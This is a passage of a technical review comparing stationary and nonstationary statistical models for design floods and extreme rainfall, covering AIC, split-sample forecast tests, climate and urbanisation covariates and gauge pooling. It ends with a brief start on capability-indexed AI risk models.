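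*A generalized design flood estimation framework under stationary and non-stationary scenarios* (Awasthi, Archfield and Sankarasubramanian, 2025) combines the two kinds of model. It calculates a single design flood for a whole planning period, using a formula that reduces to the usual stationary one when the floods have no trend. This makes the results easier to use and compare. But the extra parameter still adds estimation error, because the slope estimated from a real record is almost never exactly zero, even when the true slope is zero.

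### What the Akaike criterion protects against

Analysts often choose between stationary and nonstationary models with the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which is

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

where k is the number of parameters and L is the probability, or probability density, that the best-fitting version of the model assigns to the data. The model with the lower AIC wins. Because extra parameters always improve the fit, or at least never worsen it, each one has to raise ln L by more than 1 to earn its place.

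The criterion protects well against the five-point polynomial described earlier, but for a single trend parameter it amounts to a fairly lenient significance test. In a long record, it selects the trend when the estimated slope is more than √2 (about 1.4) standard errors from zero. That happens about 16% of the time when there is no trend and about 35% when the trend is exactly at break-even. A version corrected for small samples is slightly stricter.

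Several problems remain that the penalty was not designed to deal with.

AIC estimates how well a model would predict new data from the same years as the record, so it doesn't measure the error from extrapolating. Within a 50-year record, uncertainty about the slope adds an average of 0.02σ² to the squared error of the mean. Fifty years after the record ends, it adds 0.53σ², about 27 times as much, but AIC's penalty for the extra parameter is the same. The break-even slope doesn't depend on the forecast horizon either, but only because the calculation assumes that the trend stays linear. AIC can't test that assumption, because a curve that bends after the last measurement can have the same AIC as one that doesn't.

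Persistence is also a problem, because the usual calculation of L treats the years as independent. With 50 years of data, no trend and H = 0.8, AIC would select a trend about half the time. An analyst can include persistence in every candidate model, but must then estimate H from the same short record.

Trying many models also weakens the protection. If an analyst separately tests five covariates that are unrelated to each other and have no effect on floods, the chance that at least one beats the stationary model is about 57%. The winner will look better than it is, and its AIC does not account for the number of covariates tried.

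AIC only ranks the candidate models, which may all be poor. Lennartz and colleagues provide an example. They used rainfall simulated by a detailed climate model for 1971–2000, 2031–2060 and 2071–2100 under a high-emission scenario. In their nonstationary generalised extreme value distribution, the location parameter depends linearly on temperature, while the scale and shape parameters stay fixed. They also tested a method that uses the largest 5% of all rain events instead of one value a year, with a scale parameter that depends exponentially on temperature.

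Both nonstationary models scored better than their stationary counterparts on the small-sample version of AIC. Yet neither captured the rise in extreme rainfall well, and Lennartz and colleagues judged both unsuitable for estimating long-term changes. The first model failed mainly because it held the spread fixed, when most of the increase came from the spread. Its trend in the location improved the fit but mattered less for the largest storms than the change in spread.

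The added parameter made estimates from single 30-year periods more uncertain. On average, the nonstationary version gave higher 100-year rainfall than the stationary one in every period, but the medians differed much less. Lennartz and colleagues attribute this to a few extremely high estimates, which the extra uncertainty made more likely. They think the spread should also depend on temperature, but warn that this might amplify already large errors. When records were longer than 30 years, the method that used more rain events had roughly half the sampling error for rare storms, so it could better accommodate the additional parameter.

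## How trend models have predicted decades they were not fitted to

A split-sample test fits a model to one part of a record and scores its predictions on the rest. Hydrologists have long tested other kinds of models this way. *Projecting the future of rainfall extremes* (Iliopoulou and Koutsoyiannis, 2020) points out that studies of trends have mostly checked whether a trend is significant in the data used to fit it. A few studies have now tested trend models on later data, and the models have usually predicted it poorly.

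### Half a record to fit, half to score

A large test on floods covers 1,250 annual maximum series from the United States. Luke, Vrugt and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting nonstationary flood frequencies*, fitted log-Pearson distributions to the first half of each record and compared three predictions for the second half:

- a stationary model
- a trend model, with the fitted trend extended through the second half
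- an updated stationary model, with the parameters held at their fitted values for the end of the first half

Overall, the stationary predictions did best, and the extended trend was rarely the best. But where the river basin had physically changed during the first half of the record, for example through human activity, the updated stationary model did much better than the other two.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a river's annual maximum averages 100 cubic metres per second for 20 years, jumps to 120 when a suburb replaces farmland, and stays at 120. An analyst fits the three models to the first 40 years and predicts the next 40. Without any random scatter, the results are:

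| Model | Predicted mean, years 41–80 | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 110 | −10 |
| Updated stationary | 125 | +5 |
| Extended trend | 125, rising to 155 | +20 |

The stationary model averages the old level and the new one. The fitted line slightly overshoots the new level by year 40, and extending it adds another 30 cubic metres per second of growth that never happens. The extended trend therefore predicts worse than the stationary model, which ignores the suburb. The trend would do best if the suburb kept growing at a steady rate, but the 1,250 records suggest that changes in flood peaks seldom continue steadily for another half-record.

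The other rivers may have changed too, even though the stationary model predicted better overall. Under the break-even rule, a trend fitted to 40 years of independent data improves a forecast only if the mean changes by more than about 0.55 standard deviations over those years, and many real changes are smaller. Luke and Vrugt's group also recommend the updated model only for estimating current flood risk in altered basins, a more modest use than designing a dam for 2075.

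An earlier version of the 2017 study gave more support to trend models. *Flood Risk Analysis Using Non-Stationary Models* (Luke, Sanders and colleagues, 2015) used 1,548 records. Among those with a trend, the stationary model predicted better in about 70% of cases, but the nonstationary model always predicted better when the record was longer than 55 years. Longer records should help trend models, since doubling a record's length cuts the standard error of its slope by a factor of 2.8. But that improvement is gradual, so a sharp cut-off at 55 years is surprising. The 2017 study found that extending the trend was rarely best, and I would not use 55 years as a rule.

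Another 2015 result fits the later findings better. The nonstationary model improved markedly when Luke and colleagues identified changing rivers by their runoff coefficient, the share of rainfall that ends up in the river, instead of by trends in flood peaks. Evidence that the basin itself has changed seems to be a better guide than the peaks alone.

In the 2025 study *Single Shift Segmentation Improves Moderate Flood Estimates under Nonstationary Conditions*, Berton and Rahmani favoured the most stable segment of a record. They used 84 US gauges with more than a century of data each, 18 of them in basins with little human disturbance. Where they found a significant change point, they fitted one distribution to the years before it and another to the years after.

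At most of the 18 little-disturbed gauges, the later years gave the highest flood estimates, which Berton and Rahmani attribute to recent climate change. At several of the others, the earlier years gave higher estimates. The most stable segment need not be the most recent one, so if a river has since been dammed, that segment could describe floods that no longer occur. A change point in an undisturbed basin may also be a persistent swing, like the one in Serinaldi and colleagues' artificial river. Because the study is about estimating floods from a record, it only indirectly supports any method of forecasting later decades.

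### Sixty long rainfall records

The most detailed test on rainfall comes from one of the main critics of trend models. Iliopoulou and Koutsoyiannis collected the 60 longest daily rainfall records they could find, all covering at least 150 years. The longest, from Padua, starts in 1725. For each year they calculated the heaviest daily rainfall, total rainfall, average rainfall on wet days (more than 1 mm) and share of dry days.

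They then imagined a forecaster moving through each record and repeatedly predicting the next 30 years. The forecaster had four methods:

- **Recent mean:** the average of the last 30 years
- **Whole-record mean:** the average of all years so far
- **Recent trend:** a straight line fitted to the last 30 years and extended
- **Whole-record trend:** a straight line fitted to all years so far and extended

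For each 30-year forecast, they calculated the root-mean-square error over the individual years. They averaged these errors over all the forecasts at a gauge, then over the gauges:

| | Recent mean | Whole-record mean | Whole-record trend | Recent trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual maximum (mm) | 16.00 | 16.05 | 16.73 | 18.76 |
| Annual total (mm) | 149.07 | 154.18 | 154.77 | 174.7 |
| Average per wet day (mm) | 0.98 | 1.01 | 1.11 | 1.2 |

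The recent trend performed worst for all three. For annual maximums, its average error was 17% larger than the recent mean's. Its error also varied more from one forecast to another, with a standard deviation of 4.74 mm at a typical gauge, compared with 3.04 mm for the recent mean. Two other ways of fitting the line, both less sensitive to unusual years, did not improve the forecasts.

The two means were much closer in accuracy. If years were independent and rainfall never changed, the whole-record mean should be about 1% more accurate, because it uses more data. But the recent mean was slightly better for annual maximums and 3% better for annual totals. So average rainfall, or at least measured rainfall, probably shifts over time. Some of the shifts may come from the gauges, since Iliopoulou and Koutsoyiannis warn that a few records have long gaps, which could mean that the instrument was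 replaced or moved.

### What the 17% penalty means

The formulas behind the break-even rule give a baseline for this result. Suppose years are independent, with standard deviation σ and no trend. A forecast for a single year then misses by that year's own scatter, with variance σ², plus the error in the estimated mean, with variance σ²/30. A trend fitted to 30 years adds the error in its slope, which averages 0.434σ² over the next 30 years. The expected root-mean-square errors are

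recent mean: σ√(1 + 0.033) = 1.017σ

recent trend: σ√(1 + 0.033 + 0.434) = 1.211σ

The recent trend's error should therefore be 19% larger than the recent mean's, compared with 17% in the real data. The averaging method may explain even this small gap. Iliopoulou and Koutsoyiannis averaged the root-mean-square errors directly, which understates the effect of a few very bad forecasts. Combining their averages with the standard deviations gives errors of about 19.3 mm for the recent trend and 16.3 mm for the recent mean, a difference of 19%.

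So the trend in the last 30 years of annual maximums was about as useful for predicting the next 30 as a trend in random numbers. If trends had tended to continue, the penalty would have been smaller, at about 13% if a typical true slope were half the break-even value. Iliopoulou and Koutsoyiannis remark that rainfall trends fluctuate and "abruptly reverse". Some did, but if they had reversed more often than by chance, the penalty would probably have been above 19%.

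The same explanation fits the whole-record trend. Its penalty relative to the whole-record mean was 4% for annual maximums, and the formulas give 5–6% for records of about 150 years with no trend. The expected penalty falls from 19% when the forecaster has 30 years of data to about 2% with 120. A longer record makes the trend model safer mainly by bringing its fitted slope closer to zero.

Persistence should make the penalty larger, because it creates temporary slopes that a fitted line extends. I calculated the expected penalty for a Hurst-Kolmogorov process with no trend, again using 30 years to predict the next 30:

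| H | Extra error of the recent trend |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 19% |
| 0.6 | 26% |
| 0.7 | 34% |
| 0.8 | 41% |

After the same adjustment for averaging, the real penalties are about 19% for annual maximums, 20% for annual totals and 27% for rainfall on wet days. Only the last suggests noticeable persistence. These figures don't rule persistence out, because real trends and persistence could partly cancel each other. But trend models would have done worse in this comparison even without persistence. Iliopoulou and Koutsoyiannis say that persistence is less apparent in annual maximums than in totals or dry days.

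They also ran the contest on five artificial series of 10,000 values with no trend, using values of H from 0.6 to 0.99, and repeated it on pieces of 100 and 1,000 values to test the effect of record length. The recent mean beat the recent trend at every strength of persistence and every length. The whole-record trend forecast badly with 100 values, but almost as well as the means on longer records. For long records with H above 0.7, the recent mean also beat the whole-record mean, because values from the distant past are a poor guide to the present level.

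In the artificial series, they found the results for 100 values qualitatively similar to those for real rainfall. The methods rank similarly, but the recent trend would also rank last if years were independent. The artificial series therefore show that persistence is compatible with the rainfall results, but not that it caused them.

### Would the test have noticed climate change?

Much of the data predates most of the warming, so the results might not hold for recent decades. Iliopoulou and Koutsoyiannis compared four forecast periods common to most of the gauges: 1900–1929, 1930–1959, 1960–1989 and 1980–2009. Forecasts from the recent trend were most accurate for 1960–1989, when the line was fitted to 1930–1959, before the steepest rise in greenhouse emissions. They were no more accurate for 1980–2009 than for earlier periods, and slightly less accurate for annual totals.

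These common periods end in 2009. A separate test used the last 30 years of each record, and 35 of the 60 records run to 2018. In that test too, the recent mean predicted best on average. But 28 of those 35 gauges are in the Netherlands, and they make up almost half of the full set. Six are around Groningen, all with records from 1846 to 2018. Gauges so close together often measure the same storms, so the study contains much less independent evidence than 60 gauges might suggest.

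More importantly, the test could hardly have detected a plausible effect of warming. Suppose the annual maximum at a gauge averages 50 mm (an invented figure) and rises by 7% for each degree of warming, as does the amount of moisture that air can hold. Half a degree of warming then adds 1.75 mm. Ignoring this change would raise a forecast's root-mean-square error from 16.0 to 16.1 mm, or 0.6%. Estimating the change from 30 years of data at one gauge would raise the error by about 19%. At this gauge, a straight-line trend would predict better than a constant average only if nearly three degrees of warming occurred within the 30 years used to fit it.

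This supports the advice not to extend a 30-year trend line from a single gauge. It also means that the trend model's less accurate predictions are very weak evidence about whether warming has changed heavy rainfall.

Iliopoulou and Koutsoyiannis answer the claim that past forecasts are irrelevant in a warming climate by citing a 2019 experiment by De Luca and colleagues. The experiment built trends of the size projected by climate scenarios into a model of short bursts of rain. Over longer time steps, other variation hid the trends, and a stationary model described the extremes adequately. A real cause of change therefore doesn't always require a more complicated model. But rainfall may not behave this way everywhere. Lennartz and colleagues' simulations for Germany had a large increase in the spread of hourly rainfall, which a stationary model would miss.

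### Average errors and rare floods

The rainfall test also scored forecasts of the average annual maximum, whereas engineers need the size of the 1% event. A forecast of the average can be quite accurate while the 1% event it implies is badly wrong. Suppose the true mean for the river used earlier rises from 100 to 105 cubic metres per second, the standard deviation stays at 15, and the forecast stays at 100. The root-mean-square error increases by only 5%, but the yearly chance of exceeding the old 1% flood of 134.9 more than doubles, to 2.3%. A change in the spread would not favour one mean forecast over another in the test, even if it had a larger effect on the 1% flood.

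Luke and Vrugt's group did better on this point because they compared whole flood distributions. But half a record seldom contains many floods near the 1% level, so most of the information for choosing between models still comes from ordinary years. If floods are independent and the model is correct, a 40-year period has a 67% chance of containing no 1% flood.

The two studies also leave out the model that Koutsoyiannis recommends, a stationary model with long-term persistence. The flood study compared a stationary log-Pearson model with a trend model and its updated version. In the rainfall study, Iliopoulou and Koutsoyiannis compared four single-value forecasts and deliberately excluded forecasts of a whole probability distribution. They describe all four as "false" for the artificial series with persistence.

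This omission matters because persistence mostly affects how wide a forecast's interval should be. With a standard deviation of about 16 mm, averages over successive 30-year periods would typically differ by about 4 mm if years were independent and by about 8 mm if H = 0.8. A simple mean can beat a trend without providing any evidence about the intervals, so a test of the persistence model would have to check whether its wider intervals contain the later averages about as often as they should.

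### Tests of models with a climate covariate

A linear trend over time fitted to a single gauge is the easiest nonstationary model to outperform. Models that use a physical covariate have done better on held-out data, especially when they combine many gauges.

In *Bayesian Spatiotemporal Nonstationary Model Quantifies Robust Increases in Daily Extreme Rainfall*, Lu, Lee and Doss-Gollin (2025) fitted three models to annual maximum rainfall from 181 gauges on the western Gulf Coast of the United States, using data from 1889 to 2022. In two of the models, the location and spread of a generalised extreme value distribution varied with the logarithm of the global carbon dioxide concentration. The first of these treated each gauge separately, while the second pooled the gauges by assuming that nearby places have similar parameters and respond similarly to carbon dioxide. The third model was also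 pooled, but stationary.

They fitted each model to the odd years and tested it on the even years, then did the reverse. One of their measures, the quantile score, judges a predicted rainfall amount for a given probability. For the 100-year rainfall, each inch by which a storm exceeds the prediction costs 99 times as much as an inch by which it falls short. Lower scores are better:

| Predicted rainfall | Pooled stationary | Separate gauges, carbon dioxide | Pooled, carbon dioxide |
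|---|---|---|---|
| 10-year | 0.4671 | 0.5211 | 0.4712 |
| 50-year | 0.1689 | 0.2219 | 0.1680 |
| 100-year | 0.1027 | 0.1508 | 0.1018 |

The pooled carbon dioxide model was best for the rarer events, but by less than 1%. The pooled stationary model was slightly better for the 10-year rainfall and on two measures of the whole distribution. Lu and colleagues call the two models comparable, which seems right.

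The separate-gauge model scored 47% worse than the pooled stationary model for the 100-year rainfall. Its estimates were very uncertain because some gauges had as few as 15 years of data left after the split. This is weaker support for the warning about extra parameters than it appears, because the two models differ in both pooling and the use of carbon dioxide. Lu and colleagues did not test a stationary model that treated each gauge separately, so some of the 47% may come from giving up pooling and not from adding carbon dioxide.

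Their test is also easier than a forecast. Almost every held-out year falls between two years used for fitting, so the model never has to extend the relationship to much higher carbon dioxide levels. Scores like these are also not very sensitive to the design value. The pooled carbon dioxide model estimates that rainfall amounts for a given probability rose by 10–35% between 1940 and 2022, a substantial difference when sizing a storm drain. Yet its score for the 100-year rainfall was almost the same as that of a model with no change.

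*Non-stationarities in extreme hourly precipitation over the Piave Basin, northern Italy* (2025) compares models of extreme hourly rainfall by cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back part of the data for scoring. Letting the location parameter depend on global mean temperature improved both measures of accuracy over a model with no change over time. Letting the effect of temperature differ by month improved them substantially more.

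The simpler of these two comparisons is better evidence for a warming effect. The baseline model was constant in space and time, so the version with a separate slope for each month may have improved on it partly by capturing the ordinary difference between summer and winter storms. Cross-validation is also weak evidence of forecasting skill unless the held-out years come after the years used for fitting.

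*Modelling non-stationary flood frequency in England and Wales using physical covariates* finds annual rainfall useful for modelling flood frequency at many of 375 river gauges, but predicting floods in 2060 this way would require an estimate of the distribution of annual rainfall for that year. The study recommends exploring hybrids of statistical models and simulations that can represent changes in climate and rivers to predict floods under future conditions.

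Iliopoulou and Koutsoyiannis similarly argue that a slow climate oscillation, such as recurring changes in Atlantic air pressure, helps a 30-year rainfall forecast only if it is closely related to rainfall and can itself be predicted. Carbon dioxide is easier to project than annual rainfall or an oscillation, because its concentration changes slowly and depends largely on emissions. But a forecast based on carbon dioxide still requires its relationship with extreme rainfall at a particular place to hold at concentrations higher than any in the record.

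## When a known cause of change justifies a nonstationary model

Both sides accept a nonstationary model when a measured change explains why floods are changing. Montanari and Koutsoyiannis write that a hydrologist who knows how the urban share of a basin has grown can use this to make less biased predictions. Milly and colleagues accept such adjustments for cities, dams, drainage and groundwater pumping. The two sides disagree about whether warming also justifies a nonstationary model.

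### What a covariate has to satisfy

A forecast based on a covariate needs evidence for the cause from outside the flow record, a stable relation between the cause and the floods, and a good idea of how the cause will change.

Independent evidence matters because any two quantities that rise steadily will correlate. Slater and colleagues cite a 1926 paper by the statistician Udny Yule on such "nonsense correlations". Suppose a river's floods, the urban area around it and the global temperature all rose in a straight line for 50 years. Models based on urban area, on temperature and on time alone would fit the floods equally well, so no one could choose between them using the flow record alone. But their forecasts would differ once the city stopped growing.

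On the Wild Rice River in North Dakota, for example, floods increased abruptly after 1992, and several lines of evidence that don't depend on flood size together make wetter conditions a credible cause. USGS found that annual precipitation had increased abruptly in 1990 and that modelled soil moisture rose at about the same time. Floods had mostly come in spring, but from the mid-1990s more of them came between May and August.

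USGS found no such explanation at 55 other gauges. These were among 153 gauges with significant changes in their floods, where USGS tested annual precipitation, temperature and snowfall as covariates. It accepted a covariate only if it had changed significantly in a direction that could explain the change in floods. Farm drainage or rainfall in a particular season might explain some of the changes at the 55 gauges, but USGS did not test them.

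The relation between a cause and the floods it produces can also change. On the Powder River in Montana, the USGS related floods to annual snowfall and found that the same snowfall produced typical floods 43% smaller after 1972 than before. It attributed the shift to rising temperatures, which affect evaporation, soil moisture and snowmelt. Even with a perfect forecast of snowfall, a model fitted only to the earlier years would have overestimated typical floods after 1972 by 75%.

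Finally, a forecaster needs future values of the covariate. A dam has a completion date and operating rules, and a city may have a development plan, but annual precipitation follows no schedule or plan. For the Boone River in Iowa, USGS compared three plausible precipitation figures for 2020: the 27.8 inches that fell, a trend line's mean of 34.0 and a median of 35.8 from another regression. Each gives a different estimate of the 1% flood, so USGS averaged over the full range of possible precipitation for 2020, weighting each amount by its probability.

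### Bringing old floods up to date

Koutsoyiannis's *In defence of stationarity* (2013) separates explaining the past from modelling the future. If a city grew during the period of record and is expected to stay at its new size, he recommends adjusting the earlier flood data to present conditions, which he calls "stationarizing" the observations, and then fitting a stationary model. He would use a nonstationary model of the future only for planned and controllable changes, such as a new reservoir, because hydrologists can predict their effects deterministically.

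One way to make the adjustment is the transformed-stationary method, which Mentaschi, Vousdoukas and colleagues (2016), in *The transformed-stationary approach*, developed for series such as wave heights, water levels and river flows. It has three steps:

1. Subtract the trend T from each value y and divide by the slowly changing standard deviation S, so that x = (y − T)/S.
2. Fit an ordinary stationary distribution to the extremes of x.
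3. Convert back with y = T + Sx, using the values of T and S for the year of interest.

Suppose the urban share of a river's basin grew from 10% to 35% over the record. Suppose also that studies of similar basins show that each percentage point adds 0.8 cubic metres per second to the mean annual maximum, T, and that the standard deviation, S, stays at 15% of the mean. When the urban share was 10%, T was 100 and S was 15, so a flood of 130 had an x of 2. Today T is 120 and S is 18, so a flood with the same x would be 156. Converting every past flood to today's T and S in this way makes the record stationary.

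If x follows a normal curve, its 1% value is 2.33, and the design flood depends on the urban share as follows:

| Urban share | Mean, T | Standard deviation, S | 1% flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (start of record) | 100 | 15 | 134.9 |
| 35% (today) | 120 | 18 | 161.9 |
| 45% (planned for 2050) | 128 | 19.2 | 172.7 |

If the city grew steadily, a normal curve fitted to the unadjusted record would put the 1% flood at about 151. Today's river would exceed that level in 4.4% of years.

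Koutsoyiannis's stationary model of the future therefore relies on a nonstationary model of the past, because turning 130 into 156 requires the same 0.8 per percentage point as the forecast for 2050. The two approaches differ only in what they assume about change after today. If the city stops growing, the right design flood is 161.9. If it grows as planned, a levee built for 161.9 would face a 3.9% yearly chance of overtopping by 2050. The updated stationary model, which predicted best in altered basins, also assumes that past changes will persist and no further change will occur.

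Mentaschi and colleagues advise analysts to check that x is stationary, for example by confirming that its skew and the weight of its tails stay roughly constant. The method uses the whole record to estimate rare events, which is an advantage over splitting the record into short periods with few values in each.

But the method doesn't identify a cause. Mentaschi and colleagues suggest estimating T and S with a running mean and a running standard deviation of the series itself. T would then absorb a persistent swing as easily as the effect of a city, and the calculation wouldn't show how T will change next. The urban example avoids this problem only because its T comes from the urban share and other basins.

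### Whether warming qualifies

Warming easily meets the requirement for independent evidence, because physicists can explain it without river gauge data. Its future course depends largely on emissions. It is harder to establish whether warming has a stable, known relation with heavy rain or floods at a particular site.

British engineers already accept that a known cause of change justifies a nonstationary model of sea level. *Rapid evidence assessment of non-stationarity in sources of UK flooding* (Faulkner, Luxford and Sharkey, 2020) reports that mean sea level is the only flood variable that UK practice routinely treats as nonstationary. The link to temperature is fairly direct, because warmer seas expand and melting ice adds water. Annual mean sea level also varies much less from year to year than a river's largest flood of the year.

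There is good evidence that heavy rain has increased over large areas. According to WMO's *Regional trends in extreme events in the IPCC 2021 report*, heavy precipitation has become more frequent and intense since the 1950s over most land areas with enough data, and human-caused climate change is "likely" the main driver. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, uses "likely" to mean a probability of at least 66%. Slater and colleagues cite a global study by Sun and colleagues in which extreme rainfall had increased at about two-thirds of stations, significantly more than chance would produce.

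Floods are harder to link to temperature because they also depend on soil moisture, snow and basin size. *Topics from Chapter 11*, a summary of the IPCC's chapter on weather extremes, notes that heavy rain and floods do not always correspond. It adds that an earlier IPCC report found that floods had become more frequent in some regions and less frequent in others. In *Beyond Attributing Precipitation Extremes*, Miersch, Dunkl and colleagues (2026) conclude that changes in extreme precipitation are a poor proxy for changes in flood hazard, because some effects of higher temperatures partly counteract the heavier rain. They recommend simulating floods directly.

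In the nine states USGS studied, allowing for change raised the estimated 1% flood for 2020 by as much as 100% at some gauges and lowered it by as much as 80% at others. Most of the increases were in the eastern Dakotas, Minnesota, Iowa and Illinois, and most of the decreases were in Montana, the western Dakotas and Wisconsin. If global temperature were the covariate at all these gauges, its coefficient would have to be positive in Minnesota and negative in Montana, and a hydrologist could not choose the sign from global physics alone. This is compatible with the worldwide effect of warming on river flows that Gudmundsson and colleagues found, because rivers in different regions can change in opposite directions.

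Faulkner and colleagues found a similar gap between general and local evidence in Britain. They started with 9,749 articles and based their conclusions on the 144 they judged relevant and robust enough. Most of these studies found that both rainfall and river floods were increasing, but some of those that found no change or a decrease used several centuries of historical data. Many that found a change either gave no cause or could not settle on one. Faulkner and colleagues warn that the effects of climate or land use may remain undetectable in some places for decades.

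### Koutsoyiannis's doubts

Koutsoyiannis doubts that extreme rainfall has increased worldwide. In *Have Rainfall Patterns Changed?* (2025), Iliopoulou and Koutsoyiannis examined 22 stations with at least 200 years of rainfall totals, the 60 long daily records from their earlier forecasting test, and a reanalysis, which combines observations with a weather model to cover the whole globe. They concluded that rainfall rises and falls irregularly, with large differences between regions, and that extremes show no worldwide intensification attributable to greenhouse gases.

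The Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, published the report. Its chief statistician led the project and two people affiliated with Heritage reviewed the report, so it did not go through the independent review that a journal would arrange. The report's conclusion is stronger than the station evidence supports, but the lack of independent review isn't a reason to dismiss the data.

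In the 60 daily records, Iliopoulou and Koutsoyiannis found that the heaviest daily rainfall had mostly increased since the late nineteenth century. Nine of the stations recorded their highest daily rainfall between 2000 and 2009, more than expected by chance. Six of those nine were in the Netherlands, and Iliopoulou and Koutsoyiannis reasonably treat this as a local signal. They also point out that increases had begun before 1970, when warming was much weaker, which is a fair objection to attributing the whole rise to greenhouse gases.

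The peer-reviewed studies they cite also lean towards increases:

| Study | Period | Significant increases | Significant decreases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westra and colleagues | 1900–2009 | 8.6% of stations | 2.0% |
| Sun and colleagues | 1950–2018 | 9.1% | 2.1% |
| Papalexiou and Montanari, size of extremes | 1964–2013 | 12.9% | 9.8% |
| Papalexiou and Montanari, frequency of extremes | 1964–2013 | 19.9% | 8.1% |

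Montanari, in the last two rows, also co-wrote the "immortal" papers. If rainfall were not changing, about 2.5% of stations would show increases and another 2.5% decreases in a two-sided test at the 5% level. In the first two studies, the share of stations with decreases is close to 2.5%, and increases are more than three times as common.

Iliopoulou and Koutsoyiannis correctly object that fewer trends would be significant if the tests allowed for persistence. But persistence produces false trends in both directions, so by itself it does not explain why increases outnumber decreases four to one. Some of the surplus could come from neighbouring stations that shared the same wet decades. Even so, two of these studies used more than 8,000 stations each, compared with 60 mainly European ones, so they are better evidence about the world as a whole.

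The evidence against intensification comes mainly from the reanalysis. Its extremes are slightly smaller on average in 1993–2022 than in 1950–1979, and no decade has a significantly high number of record highs. It has the advantage of covering Africa, South America and the parts of Asia where long records are missing. But Iliopoulou and Koutsoyiannis themselves call gauges the most reliable source of rainfall data, and they rejected several other global datasets for containing implausible values. The reanalysis also uses far fewer observations in the 1950s than in recent decades, so it is a weak basis for measuring a small change between the two periods.

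They also treat regional differences as evidence against a single driver such as carbon dioxide, although climate models simulate such differences under warming. The report does support the narrower claim that most gauges cannot provide a useful estimate of warming's effect by themselves, and the peer-reviewed studies don't contradict it. About nine in ten of the stations in the first two studies had no significant trend.

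*Robust climate attribution of modern floods needs palaeoflood science* raises a similar doubt about floods. It uses records covering centuries to millennia in western and southwestern Europe, where some floods before the twentieth century were much larger than modern ones. Natural variation can therefore be very large, and a recent flood need not be unprecedented. The records don't rule out an effect of warming, because a river that had larger floods under an earlier natural climate can still flood more often now than it would have without human greenhouse gas emissions.

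### How reliable a projection has to be

Montanari and Koutsoyiannis require reliable projections before a planner uses them, while Milly and colleagues answer that "reliability" is a relative term. A simple calculation shows how much reliability is enough. Suppose a projection gives a change of g per degree of warming, and the true local change is b. A planner who ignores the projection makes an error of b per degree, and one who uses it makes an error of b − g. If g is positive, using the projection is more accurate whenever

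b > g/2

For example, if physics suggests that heavy rain increases by 7% per degree of warming, using that figure improves the forecast at any site where the true rate is above 3.5%, because a projection less than twice the true rate is still closer to it than an assumption of no change. But if the true rate is zero or negative, using the figure increases the bias, as Montanari and Koutsoyiannis warned. Getting the sign and rough size of the change right matters more than precision, and for many rivers even the sign is uncertain.

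Milly and colleagues suggest testing how reliable the models are by running them with the historical record of greenhouse gases and comparing the results with accurate hydrological data. The comparison should cover variance, persistence and apparent trends as well as averages, since a model that reproduced the average but not the natural swings would be a poor guide to rare events.

Slater and colleagues advise against presuming nonstationarity everywhere just because the climate is changing. They see value in nonstationary methods mainly where there are good reasons to suspect "physically plausible and predictable drivers of change". They add that the cause of a sudden change may be obvious, as when a reservoir is filled, but gradual changes are harder to attribute because natural and human influences can interact. By this standard, a modest allowance for heavier rain is justified in regions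 where physical theory and records from many gauges both indicate it. The case for a nonstationary flood model is much weaker on a river where warming brings heavier storms but also less snow and drier soil.

### Pooling gauges

Take the rainfall gauge used earlier, with an average annual maximum of 50 mm and a standard deviation of 16 mm, and suppose the temperature rises steadily by 1°C over 50 years. The estimated effect has a standard error of about 16% per degree, more than twice the 7% that physics suggests. Averaging the estimates from many gauges reduces this error, but less so if the gauges share the same weather. If the scatter at every pair of gauges has correlation ρ, then m gauges are worth only

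m / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent ones. The standard error of the average effect, in percentage points per degree, is then:

| Gauges | No correlation | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 8.3 |
| 100 | 1.6 | 3.8 | 7.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 7.0 |

With a correlation of 0.2 between gauges, a thousand of them provide only about as much information as five independent ones. Adding gauges in the same district therefore helps much less than adding gauges far enough away to record different storms.

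Pooling also assumes that the sites respond similarly. Suppose the true effect varies between gauges with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points per degree. With 100 gauges and a correlation of 0.05, the pooled average would typically miss the true effect at any one gauge by about 6 points. That is still much better than the 16-point error of an estimate from the gauge's own record. But an average across Minnesota and Montana, where floods have changed in opposite directions, could be wrong for both.

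USGS's nine-state study fitted each gauge separately, so it did not gain from pooling data across gauges. Its estimates of the mean flood were more than twice as variable at gauges with under 70 years of data as at the others. *The joint effect of changes in urbanization and climate on trends in floods* (Over, Marti and colleagues, 2025), by another group at the agency, pooled data from 127 Midwestern basins where the share of land under roofs and pavement had changed by at least 4%. The group chose basins with little overlap to limit double counting of the same water, but neighbouring basins can still flood in the same storm.

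When Over and colleagues analysed each gauge separately, they could usually measure the effect of year-to-year climate variation but not the effect of urbanisation. This makes sense because the weather varies widely from year to year, while urbanisation increases slowly. They then used panel regression, which analyses all the basins together to estimate a shared effect of urbanisation, and got much more certain results.

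They also found that urbanisation had less effect on rarer floods. In one version of the panel model, the effect was not significant for floods with less than a 10% yearly chance, and in the other it was not significant for the 1% flood. Over and colleagues think the first result is probably correct for these basins. A likely reason is that in a very large storm, saturated soil sheds water almost as pavement does. For the invented river, urban growth was assumed to increase the mean and the spread in the same proportion, which raised the 1% flood from 134.9 to 161.9. If the river behaved like these Midwestern basins, its ordinary floods could grow just as much while its 1% flood stayed close to 134.9.

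## How AI risk models indexed to capability extrapolate

A model that relates floods to urban area has the same mathematical structure as one that relates AI-caused harm to capability. In each, the modeller makes a distribution depend on a covariate that has been rising, then applies that relation to covariate values higher than any on record.

### The form of the models

The simplest capability-indexed risk model gives the expected number of harmful events as

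λ(c) = exp(α + βc)

where c is the capability index. The rate is e^α when c is zero, and each additional unit of capability multiplies it by e^β. If β is 0.3, one unit raises the rate by 35%, and ten units multiply it by 20. The index can be a score on one test or a composite of many. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), for example, combines results from many tests into a single estimated capability for each AI model.

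Severity can depend on capability too. A common distribution for losses above a high threshold is the generalised Pareto,

P(loss > x) = (1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ), with σ = exp(b₀ + b₁c)

where σ sets the scale of the losses and ξ the heaviness of the tail. *Probabilistic forecasting of weather-driven faults in electricity networks* (2026) uses this kind of scale with rainfall as the covariate. In its simulated example b₁ is 0.85, so each unit of the covariate multiplies the scale by 2.3.

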